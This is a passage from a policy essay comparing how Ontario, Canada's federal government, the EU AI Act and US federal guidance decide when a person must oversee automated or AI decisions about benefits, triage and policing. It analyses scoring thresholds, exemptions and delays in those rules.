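The directive is weaker on human oversight. Its introduction warns about automation bias, and one of its six principles calls for "clear ongoing human oversight" of AI systems, but its "Requirements" section does not include such oversight. The principle still has some force, because deputy ministers, the senior officials who run ministries, must ensure that their ministries implement the principles as well as the requirements. A ministry might also choose human review as one of its controls for a risky system. But the directive does not identify any decision that a person must check, or specify what an overseer should look for. In exceptional circumstances, a ministry can apply to the committee for an exemption.

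The larger gap is that the directive does not cover hospitals, universities, school boards, municipalities or children's aid societies unless they are provincial agencies. The government only suggests that these organisations adopt the directive's principles. The hospital with the triage program therefore has no duty under either the directive or section 6 to put a nurse at the desk.

In January 2026 Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner and its Human Rights Commission tried to fill part of this gap by publishing joint principles for public bodies, which cover AI systems from design to retirement. *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026), by the law firm Lerners, describes six principles of equal weight. The first, validity and reliability, calls for independent testing before a body uses a system and regular checks afterwards. The principles use the Act's definition of AI, interpreted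 broadly enough to include spam filters.

Public bodies do not have to follow these principles. However, the two watchdogs have announced that they will use them to assess how organisations adopt AI, so a hospital facing a privacy or discrimination complaint would have reason to show that it had followed them. The principles therefore have some practical weight where the watchdogs already have powers, but cannot make section 6 apply.

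### Who should set the trigger

The government argued that it had to leave so much to regulation because technology moves quickly. At a committee hearing on 14 November 2024, recorded by the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024), Chris Glover, an opposition member, complained that the bill used the word "regulation" 52 times and "transparency" once. McCarthy replied that AI and cyber attacks were changing so fast that the government had to be "nimble and agile". He promised to consult experts and the privacy commissioner and to publish proposed regulations on a public registry, and said he would answer for them to the Assembly. Nabilah Chowdhury of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs much of Canada's AI research programme, supported a flexible law that would not need constant amendment. She also wanted the rules quickly, with as little bureaucracy as possible.

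Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner, appeared after the minister. She accepted that regulations suit standards that need to evolve, but she wanted the statute itself to require that AI be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, transparent, accountable and respectful of human rights. She also wanted it to ban a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or predicting crime from personality traits alone. She said the Law Commission, the Human Rights Commission, the Ontario Bar Association and the law professor Teresa Scassa shared her view that the basic limits belonged in statute. Ali Abbas Mehboob Hirji of Computek College, who had come to support the bill, agreed with her on that point.

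McCarthy had told Glover earlier that day that the bill already contained such principles, including that AI must always be subject to human judgment. The sections that became law do not support this claim, because human oversight appears only in section 6, where it depends on a regulation. McCarthy also told the committee that the framework gave the commissioner a role in overseeing how public bodies carried out the regulations. The AI sections do not mention her, and she asked for that role in her own appearance.

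The argument from changing technology is sound for the definition of AI and for technical tests, which can go out of date, but it is much less convincing for the circumstances in which a person must oversee the system. Losing a benefit or waiting too long in an emergency department will matter just as much whatever kind of program is involved. Yet the legislature fixed the definition of AI, the part most exposed to technical change, and left open which decisions are serious enough to need a person. The government did set a trigger in its own directive, which took effect a week after the bill became law and requires disclosure whenever AI is involved in a decision that directly affects a member of the public. The technology did not prevent the drafters from putting similar words in section 6.

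Regulation has also been slow. Bill 194 went from introduction to Royal Assent in about six and a half months. The first regulations took another 16 months, and two years after Royal Assent there was still no sign of one on AI. There may be good reasons for the delay. Hospitals, school boards and small municipalities need different rules, and consulting them takes time. A badly drafted trigger for the oversight duty could also do harm. But the government asked for flexibility so that it could respond quickly, and it should expect people to judge it partly on speed.

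The critics argued that legislation would expose the important choices to public debate. The hearings put their objections on the record, but the debate changed very little. Written submissions closed on the evening of Friday 15 November, amendments were due the following Tuesday, and the committee planned to go through the bill clause by clause the next day. The law firm Fasken, in *Ontario's public sector cyber security legislation receives royal assent* (2024), identified only one significant amendment since the bill's introduction, which exempted the Legislative Assembly. A registry with a longer consultation could give critics more influence than those few days did, although no member would have to vote on the outcome.

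Principles alone would also have done less than their supporters hoped. After the bill passed, Kosseim wrote in *Bill 194* that the need for flexibility could justify leaving technical details, but not principles, to regulation. Hardly anyone would defend unsafe or unreliable AI, so a principle against it is easy to enact and settles little. A hospital could sincerely accept that its triage program must be safe and still believe that a monthly report is enough, so patients also need a rule about who examines them and when.

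Kosseim's case for independent oversight is stronger, as Ontario's voluntary registry of AI tools illustrates. The Law Commission counted eight tools on it in March 2021 and found the same eight, and no others, in June 2024. Without an outside body that can ask questions, it is hard to know whether the government had stopped adopting new tools or had just stopped listing them. Kosseim would have gained powers from her own proposal, but the Law Commission, which did not share that stake, reached a similar conclusion and proposed a separate AI commissioner chosen by agreement between the parties in the Assembly.

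The Law Commission also drafted the most complete alternative to the bill. It would have applied section 5 to every public sector entity that uses AI, and required a public registry, notice to the people affected and an impact assessment before use. It left the risk categories to regulations. Its weakness is its breadth, because if a spam filter counts as AI, every library and school board would have to register its own, which is the sort of bureaucracy that Chowdhury warned about. The draft also rewrote section 5 at length but proposed no change to section 6, so the duty to have a person oversee the system would still have applied only once cabinet made regulations.

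The two sides are closer than the hearings suggest, because both accept that regulations should fill in detail. They differ over what should happen until cabinet makes those regulations. Under the Act as passed, no body owes the duty until then, so delay leaves the people affected by AI systems without its protection. If the statute had contained a default trigger, such as any decision that could deny someone a benefit or treatment, the duty would have applied without regulations, and agencies would have had to press ministers for exemptions. Agencies are much better placed to do that than patients are to press for a regulation. British ministers can adjust what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the European Commission can amend its list of high-risk uses, but in both cases the legislature first enacted a trigger that applies even if they do nothing. Ontario could have done the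 same and kept nearly all the flexibility it wanted.

### A regulation for the triage desk

The following terms illustrate what filling in section 6 might involve. They are not Ontario law, and the government has not proposed them.

1. Section 6 of the Act applies to every public hospital that has an emergency department.
2. The prescribed circumstances are that the hospital uses an AI system to set, suggest or change the order in which emergency patients see a doctor, whether or not a member of staff confirms the result.
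3. A nurse or doctor must assess each patient and record a level of urgency before seeing the system's level.
4. If the two levels differ, the more urgent one applies. The nurse or doctor may replace it at any time by recording a reason, and needs nobody's approval.
5. The hospital must keep both levels on file. Each month a named senior clinician must compare them with what happened to the patients, and must suspend the system if it is putting patients at risk.
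6. The hospital must display a notice at the desk that it uses the system. The nurse or doctor must tell any patient who asks which level the system suggested and which one applies.

Suppose a 60-year-old woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea. The program detects nothing alarming in her pulse or blood pressure and suggests level 4. An experienced nurse would suspect a heart attack and choose level 2. Small changes to the draft determine whether the nurse's judgment affects her care in time.

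| What the regulation settles | The draft | A weaker wording | What the weaker wording does to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The system suggests the order, even if staff confirm it | The system sets the order "without human involvement" | The nurse's click takes the hospital outside section 6 |
| Timing | The nurse records her own level first | The nurse "reviews" the system's level | The nurse starts from a 4 and may see no reason to change it |
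| Authority | The nurse can change the level alone | A supervisor must approve changes | She waits while the nurse looks for the supervisor |
| Person responsible | The clinician who assesses her | "A designated individual" | The hospital may name a manager who never meets her |

The monthly comparison in term 5 serves to find patterns of error so that the program can be corrected for later patients. If the department sees 200 patients a day and the program rates 2 per cent of them as less urgent than they are, it makes four such errors a day, or 120 in a 30-day month. Someone who looks only at the end of the month could discover that the program often rates jaw pain wrongly and have it corrected, but those 120 patients would already have waited. A regulation that contained term 5 without terms 3 and 4 would still provide oversight within the words of section 6.

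Under this draft the nurse assesses everyone, so the program saves her no time and the hospital is paying for a second opinion. This may be worth having, since the program will sometimes detect a danger that a tired nurse has missed, and under term 4 its more urgent rating would then apply. But a hospital that bought the program to shorten queues would have some reason to object. Cabinet could try to limit term 3 to patients whom the program rates as level 4 or 5, for whom a wrong rating means the longest wait. However, the nurse could then infer from a request for an assessment that the program had rated the case as minor. Including a random sample of the more urgent patients would partly hide this, but would give back some of the time saved.

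Term 1 determines who is protected, though it looks like the simplest choice. Cabinet might reuse the list from its cyber security regulation, which hospitals already know. That list names only certain grades of hospital, so cabinet would need to check that it covers every emergency department. A private clinic that runs its own triage program would not be covered whatever cabinet did, because the Act applies only to public sector entities.

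Even the full draft would depend heavily on the hospital's good faith. On a busy night a nurse might look at the screen first and enter the program's number, and the patient's level would be just as valid under section 13. Nobody outside the hospital would see the records that might reveal the habit. Cabinet's risk management powers under section 5 include reporting, so it could prescribe the hospital under that section too and require it to send the ministry the monthly comparison. If nurses at one hospital agreed with the program in 99 per cent of cases and nurses elsewhere agreed in 85 per cent, the ministry would at least know which hospital to question first.

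## Canada's federal directive: an oversight duty set by an impact score

Unlike Ontario, Canada's federal government has specified when human oversight is required. Since April 2020, a federal department that builds or buys software to make or support decisions about people has had to complete a questionnaire before using it. The resulting score determines whether an official must make the final decision, and this duty applies without further action by ministers.

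The Treasury Board, a committee of federal ministers that sets rules for running departments, created this system in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive binds about 97 institutions, by the Government of Canada's count. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, traces it to a white paper written in 2017 by Michael Karlin, an employee of the board's Secretariat. The Secretariat, the department that serves the board, maintains the questionnaire.

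### From questionnaire to duties

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page last modified in May 2026, a department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, to make sure the answers describe what the department built. The department publishes the second result on the government's open-data website and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

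The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, which the Secretariat calls mitigation. The risk questions include whether the program can explain its outputs, how long a decision's effects last, whether they are reversible, and what personal information the system uses. The answers produce a score, which determines an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).

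The level then determines what the department must do. The table below follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The board amended the directive in 2025, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level, according to the Secretariat's current guidance.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
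| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | People can intervene at set points, and a human makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
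| Approval to operate | None | None | The deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board |

The requirements change most between levels II and III. At level II, a program may refuse a benefit without any official seeing the file. At level III, an official must make the decision, staff must take courses, and the head of the department must approve the system. The notice and explanation that claimants receive also vary with the level.

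At every impact level, a department must test for bias before launch, consult its lawyers, monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision. The department therefore monitors a level II system, but it may discover a problem only after sending thousands of letters.

The directive requires an official to make the final decision at level III, but the 2023 text does not set a minimum time per case or list the documents the official must read. A benefits officer who signed 60 files an hour would arguably comply, provided that she had taken the required training courses.

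### How the score works

Suppose her department completes the questionnaire for its fraud-scoring program. The maximum points below are the real ones, and the department's scores are invented.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
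| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | **93** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | 58 |
| **All safeguards** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The department has 93 of the 169 risk points, a raw score of 55 per cent. Level II covers 26 to 50 per cent and level III covers 51 to 75, so the raw score puts the program at level III, and the officer must keep making the final decisions.

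But a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score. This department has 62 of 77 points, or 80.5 per cent, so it qualifies. Its score becomes 55 × 0.85 = 46.75 per cent, which puts the program at level II. At that level, the directive does not require an official to make the final decision, so the department may let the program issue refusals by itself, unless the benefit statute prevents it.

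The deduction is all or nothing. With 61 safeguard points, the department would have scored 79.2 per cent, received no deduction and stayed at level III. A single point, perhaps for a slightly better audit trail, can therefore determine whether a person decides each claim.

The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is close enough to a boundary. A system drops from level III to level II if its raw score is no higher than about 58.8 per cent, because 58.8 × 0.85 is roughly 50. By the same calculation, a system drops from level IV to level III if its raw score is no higher than about 88.2 per cent. At level III, a human must still make the final decision, but the department needs approval from its own head instead of the Treasury Board. A system with a raw score of up to about 29.4 per cent can drop from level II to level I and avoid peer review.

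### Should good safeguards remove the human decision?

A reasonable argument for the deduction is that a system's risk depends on how often it makes mistakes as well as on how much harm each mistake does. A department that has cleaned its data, keeps a record of how the program reached each result and runs an accessible appeal process will probably make fewer mistakes and correct more of them, and the deduction rewards that work. It could also leave claimants better off, since a good appeal process may protect them more than an officer who spends a minute on each file.

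However, the department can earn most of its safeguard points for measures that would not help the officer, or anyone else, notice a wrong refusal. The questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and the appeal process. Privacy measures are worthwhile, but they do not reveal that a payslip contradicts the program's income figure. The department could score zero for consultation and still reach 62 points, because the other safeguards are worth 67.

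The deduction also leaves the harm from each mistake unchanged. A woman who cannot pay her rent after a wrongful refusal loses just as much if the department has excellent privacy controls. If the refusal is serious enough to need a human decision before the deduction, it is hard to see why it would not need one afterwards.

The deduction is easier to defend for duties that concern the department's general competence, such as training courses and the deputy head's approval. The Treasury Board could keep it for those duties and use the raw score to determine whether a human must make the decision. In the example, the officer would keep her role, and the department's safeguards would still reduce some of its other duties.

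That would cost money, because the directive requires a human to make every final decision at level III, including the easy approvals. A narrower duty would be more useful. If the program approved the 378 files that score 80 or below and the officer examined only the 42 that score higher, she could spend ten minutes on each in the same seven-hour day. Neither level currently requires this, because level II allows the department to remove her altogether and level III spreads her time over all 420 files.

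A department cannot move down a level just by carrying out the measures its level requires. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department must complete a new assessment with updated information. But improved safeguards could count towards the 62 points in that assessment, and the department could then remove the official.

### Harm is only part of the score

The "Decision" and "Impact" areas, which deal most directly with the decision and its effects, are together worth 60 of the 169 points. A program with the worst possible answers in both and no points elsewhere would score 35.5 per cent, which is level II. It would need about 27 more points from its project, technology and data to reach level III, though a real system is unlikely to score zero in every other area. The data questions alone are worth 55 points, slightly more than the impact questions.

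As a result, two programs might refuse the same benefit to the same people, yet the one with simpler technology and less sensitive data could score too low to trigger the oversight duty that applies to the other. Simple technology does reduce some risks, since officials can explain and check a simple rule more easily. But Robodebt's calculation was simple division, and that simplicity did not help the people who received the debts.

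The 2023 directive describes level III in terms of harm, as decisions with high impacts that can be difficult to reverse. But a department must apply the duties set by its score, even if the description of a higher level fits the decision better. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding the context, the type of technology and the data to the description of each level. That would match the descriptions more closely to the score without giving harm more weight.

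The rule for unknown answers is harder to justify. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If the benefits department had never investigated the matters that gave it nine of its 93 points, it would score 84, or 49.7 per cent, and be at level II without the deduction. The Secretariat asks departments to answer every question so that the score is accurate, but the scoring rule gives them a reason not to investigate too closely.

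Giving unknown answers the highest score would reverse that incentive. But it would be unfair early in the design phase, when a department may not yet have chosen its data or its supplier. The Treasury Board could apply the rule at the second assessment, just before launch, when a department ought to know both.

### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems, and those scores determine how much outside scrutiny the systems receive. Peer review is the main protection against a score that is too low. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first confirm the impact level by comparing the department's answers with the available information. If the assessment needs updating, they should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. They then examine matters such as data quality, fairness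 and staff training. The department must publish the reviewers' report or a plain-language summary of it before the system launches.

The guide recommends allowing one to three months for this. Reviewers generally need at least five years' experience, and the guide suggests looking for both technical and ethical expertise. A careful reviewer could easily notice that the benefits department answered "unknown" to questions about its own data.

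But the department chooses the reviewer, may pay her, and decides whether she has a conflict of interest. To limit this problem, the guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict, advises departments to look for reviewers outside their own staff, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on a department wanting a critical review of a system it has already paid to build.

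The bigger weakness is at level I, where no review is required. A department that gives itself 42 points or fewer, just under 25 per cent, does not have to let an outside expert check whether it should have scored 60. The public can read the published assessment but rarely knows enough about the system to contradict it. The Secretariat could review a random sample of level I assessments each year, which would cost far less than reviewing them all and would make it riskier for departments to invent a low score.

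### What changed in 2025

The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. Officials had published detailed proposals in autumn 2024, and two of those proposals would make it easier to find out whether human oversight works.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and "human overrides of the decision or assessment made by the system", and to use those records to identify and correct problems. The benefits officer's single override a day would not by itself show whether she was following the score blindly. But if claimants won 15 of every 41 appeals against her refusals, the department would have good reason to suspect that she was.

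The other proposal was a compliance report summarising how the system was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements. Before launch, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme would approve the report and send it to the Secretariat, which would publish an annual summary of these reports. The stated goal was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that officials were dissatisfied with compliance, or at least with their ability to check it.

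The government's published account of what the board adopted, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, is short. It lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies, but does not mention overrides or compliance reports. Guidance that cites the amended directive by subsection gives some further clues to its contents.

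| Proposal in 2024 | Evidence since the amendment | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A senior official approves each update to the assessment | The guidance says departments must "review, approve and update" it, and cites the directive | Adopted |
| Departments send the Secretariat a compliance summary before launch | The guidance cites a reporting subsection 6.5.2, the number proposed for this duty and absent from the 2023 text | Probably adopted |
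| Departments record human overrides | The peer review rule has moved from 6.3.5 to 6.3.7, so two new subsections appear to precede it, and the override rule was proposed for that part | Possibly adopted |
| The Secretariat publishes an annual summary of compliance | None in the government's short account or the guidance | Unclear |

A subsection's number is weak evidence of what it requires, particularly for overrides, because the board could have put a different provision there. The board could also have reworded either duty before adopting it.

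Even if the board adopted the compliance report as proposed, the official who signs it would be the one responsible for the programme. She probably wants the system to launch and may have promised savings from it. Her signature makes it harder for her to say later that nobody told her about the directive, but it gives the Secretariat an independent view of the system only if the Secretariat's staff compare the summary with the assessment and the peer review.

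### Weak enforcement and missing systems

A claimant cannot enforce the directive. Mabkhout explains that Canadian law generally treats directives as internal rules for officials, which give outsiders no rights. An official who breaches one risks administrative sanctions. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board chooses the measures, within the limits of the federal financial administration statute. If a department at level III let software refuse a claim alone, the claimant would have to challenge the refusal on general legal grounds, much as she would in Ontario.

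Mabkhout notes, however, that a government can adopt and amend a directive more quickly than a regulation, which requires a heavier procedure, and can use a directive to test a rule before turning it into a regulation. The Treasury Board set a trigger for the oversight duty when it launched this directive in March 2019, and has amended the surrounding rules three times since. Parliament could now put the main duties into a statute and leave the questionnaire to the board, so that a claimant could rely on the duties in court.

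The exemption for systems acquired before April 2020 ends if a department upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. The department keeps the exemption if it only installs security patches, moves the system to new servers or retrains it without significantly affecting how it works. A department could therefore keep a fraud-scoring program from 2019, retrain it on new data every year and never complete an assessment. The exemption made sense when the directive was new, because departments could not assess every old system at once. It is much less reasonable after more than six years, and the Treasury Board could end it by setting a final date for the remaining systems.

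For newer systems, a department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government review board for an exception. The department must explain why, and its chief information officer and the assistant deputy minister responsible for the project must both approve the request first.

*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the advocacy group AIGS Canada, calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The group compares these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. Such a standard might suit a level IV system whose mistakes are irreversible, but it would be excessive for a program that sorts routine applications by complexity. The government's 2025 amendments partly met the request for monitoring, but the government's short summary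 of the changes does not mention safety cases.

The number of departments that comply is hard to determine. The government's first public register of AI listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to Mabkhout, including some that departments were still studying or developing. Comparing that figure with the number of published assessments would not reveal the compliance rate, because many AI systems make no decisions about people and need no assessment. The directive also covers simpler software that might not appear in an AI register. The proposed annual summary would help by showing how many systems departments had reported, but a department that wrongly believed its program was just a calculation would not report it.

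## The European Union and the United States: oversight duties for listed uses

A Canadian department scores its own system to find out whether an official must make the final decision. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead sets oversight requirements by category of use. It classifies systems intended for listed uses as high-risk and applies its strictest duties short of prohibition to them, including human oversight. US federal agencies use a general definition and a list of uses that the White House presumes meet it. A list is quicker to apply than a long questionnaire, and a department cannot avoid the duties by improving its privacy controls. However, a list covers only the uses that its drafters thought of.

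The European duties for listed uses do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### What the European list covers

Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas. The table below summarises the entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* for the four areas that matter most to public authorities.

| Area | Listed uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Essential services and benefits | Evaluating who is eligible for essential public benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; ranking emergency calls and emergency patients |
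| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; lie detection; evaluating evidence; profiling people during an investigation |
| Migration and borders | Lie detection; assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, other than by checking travel documents |
| Justice | Helping a judicial authority to research facts and law and apply the law to a case |

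None of these entries requires the software to decide alone. In a draft example on its *Essential Services* page, the European Commission treats a program that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk, even though a case handler makes the decision. The program is therefore high-risk with or without the benefits officer's signature, whereas that signature might take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Ontario's hypothetical triage program would also be on the list, whether or not a nurse confirmed each patient's level.

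The Act applies only to AI, which it defines, much as Ontario does, as a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not every automated decision-making system meets that definition. Annex III lists reclaiming benefits, but Robodebt's averaging arguably falls outside the definition, as it does in Ontario. An EU agency could therefore repeat that scheme without operating a high-risk system, although Article 22 would still apply.

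The list omits some important government uses. It does not mention choosing which tax returns to audit, unless the work belongs to a criminal investigation. It also leaves out ranking families for a visit by a social worker, as well as permits and licences. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, warns that biased scoring of permit and licence applications can restrict people's rights, and gives this as an example of bias in systems outside the high-risk category. The Omnibus lets agencies process sensitive data to look for such bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to look for it or to have anyone oversee the scoring.

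### The exemption for minor tasks

A program can work on benefit claims without having much effect on them. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". As the text in the European Commission's *Article 6* shows, the exemption is available in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
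- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for a listed assessment.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough for an exemption, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however modest its task. The fraud score is a form of profiling, so its developer cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the score only prepares the officer's work.

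Without this exclusion, almost every score would lead to a dispute about how much it influenced the official. The exclusion also makes the Act rather blunt, because a program that ranks claims by the applicant's circumstances, so that the most urgent are paid first, gets the same classification as one that refuses them. Canada's four impact levels could distinguish the two, but the Act has only one high-risk category.

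A more serious weakness of the exemption is that, in several of the European Commission's examples, it depends on careful human work. The Commission would exempt a program that summarises medical reports for case handlers deciding healthcare benefit claims, because they must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt software that transcribes and summarises an interview, if the case handler attended and can check the summary.

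Suppose the benefits officer has a minute for each claim, and the summary of a 40-page report omits that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. The officer will probably never notice the omission. Because the program is exempt, the Act does not require her agency to give her the time or training to check the full report. The exemption is based on the assumption that she reviews the report properly, but it removes the agency's duty to ensure that she does.

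The Commission could fix this by exempting such a tool only if the agency using it can show that its staff read the original documents. The tool would then save less time, but an officer who has no time to read the reports is deciding from the summary, which therefore materially influences the outcome.

### Who decides that a system is exempt

The provider first decides whether a system is high-risk. The provider is usually the company that sells the system, or the agency itself if it develops one for its own use. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and show it to the national authorities if they ask. The law firm Freshfields describes this as allowing providers to "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk.

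A company that sells benefits software has an interest in avoiding high-risk classification, because an exempt product is cheaper to bring to market. It also controls much of the evidence, since classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and sales material. The European Commission tries to prevent providers from abusing this. A clause in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them, and a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its materials do not consistently exclude such uses.

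An agency may also take on the provider's duties if it buys a general chatbot and adapts its purpose so that it recommends which claims to refuse. By the same reasoning, an agency that told its officers to rely on the medical summaries alone could be changing a purpose that the provider had limited to assistance. The argument is weaker if the agency gives officers too many files to read but never tells them to rely on the summaries alone.

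National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise these classifications. An exempt system must still appear in an EU database, along with the condition the provider relied on. The Omnibus deleted the requirement to add what Statewatch's *Annex II* records as "a short summary of the grounds". Regulators can still demand the full assessment, but they now have less information for deciding which assessments to demand. An outsider who sees only "narrow procedural task" can hardly tell whether the description is fair.

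The Commission also missed the 2 February 2026 deadline that Article 6 set for guidelines with practical examples. It published a draft in May, and the consultation was open until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them, so a provider takes a risk if it ignores an example that matches its system.

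### Changing the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III or modify an entry. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider. They include how independently the system acts, whether a person can override it, how much harm it has already done, whether the people affected can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and how easily someone can correct the result. The Commission must also weigh the system's benefits.

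These are sensible criteria for assessing a system that ranks families for social-work visits. A family cannot opt out, the agency has far more power than the family does, and separating a child from her parents is hard to undo. The risk is reduced by the social worker's ability to override the ranking, and a good ranking may protect a child sooner. The Commission could well find the risk high enough. It would also have to argue that the ranking concerns "access to and enjoyment of" an essential public service, a description that fits poorly because the family did not ask to be investigated.

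Selecting tax returns for an ordinary audit is even harder to fit into any of the eight areas. The Commission can add uses only in areas where the legislature already expected risks, so it probably could not add this one, however strong the evidence of harm. The EU would have to amend the Act itself.

The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. It can also amend the four conditions for the exemption, but only on "concrete and reliable evidence". The European Parliament or the Council can block any such change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Ontario's legislature kept less control over the regulations that will determine when its oversight duty applies.

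It is unclear when the Commission can first use Article 7 to amend the list. The amended Act gives it this power for five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic extensions unless Parliament or the Council objects. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply to Annex III systems. The cautious reading is that the Commission can monitor and prepare before then but not amend the list.

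### What the Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed them by 16 months. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union delayed the duties because, it said, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply with requirements whose technical details did not yet exist.

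Older systems get longer. A high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Consider the same fraud-scoring program on three dates:

| What the agency does | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Starts using it in November 2027 and never changes the design significantly | By 2 August 2030 |
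| Starts using it in November 2027 and redesigns it in 2028 | On the redesign |
| Starts using a newly developed version in January 2028 | Immediately |

An agency that launches a month early can therefore gain 32 months to comply. The Omnibus recitals extend this advantage to later copies of the same model. An agency could buy the program in 2029 and still have until August 2030, if the provider first put that model on the market in time and has not changed its design. The deadline is still better than Canada's rule for systems acquired before April 2020, which has no end date. But it gives agencies a reason to put off improvements, because a substantial redesign brings the duties forward even if it makes the program more accurate.

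Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to oversee a program that recommends benefit refusals. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including one on using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. A duty to support staff in learning about AI, which the Omnibus softened, has applied since the same date. General provisions of the Act began to apply in August 2026. For a claimant who wants a person to consider her case, the main EU-wide protection is still Article 22 of the GDPR.

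### The US federal test: a "principal basis"

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for US federal agencies. In April 2025 it issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety.

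The memorandum also lists purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including deciding requests for important federal benefits, assessing individuals' risk in law enforcement, and diagnosing patients. An agency's own officials, including its chief AI officer, may still conclude that a particular use on the list does not meet the definition.

An agency with a high-impact system must follow minimum practices. It must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the system's operators. It must provide human oversight suited to the use, and give people affected by a decision access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. It should also seek feedback from users and the public.

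The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after a written assessment. The officer must find that the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The first ground is narrow, since human review seldom makes a benefits decision more dangerous. The second is easier to interpret broadly. An agency with a large backlog could sincerely believe that reviewing each refusal would impede its operations, even if the backlog was its reason for buying the software. Agencies must report waivers to OMB, which can then question them. The memorandum also exempts limited pilot projects and does not cover national security systems.

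Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place, and were to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. The best place to check how many complied is the agencies' annual inventories of AI uses, but these depend on each agency's own classification. If an agency decides that a score is not a principal basis for a decision, the practices do not apply and it has no gap to report. In December 2025 OMB issued a separate memorandum, M-26-04, on the accuracy and political neutrality of the large language models that agencies buy.

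The American threshold, "principal basis", is more demanding than the EU's "materially influencing". A score can materially influence an officer who also considers a payslip and an interview without being a principal basis for her decision. The American test therefore leaves more room to argue that the official's own judgment mattered more than the score. That argument ought to fail for the officer with a minute per file, but proving that she relied on the score would be as hard as it is under the SCHUFA ruling.

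### Three approaches in the states

The federal memorandum does not directly bind state governments, which run unemployment insurance and administer much of the health and food assistance for people on low incomes. State law therefore matters more for many claimants.

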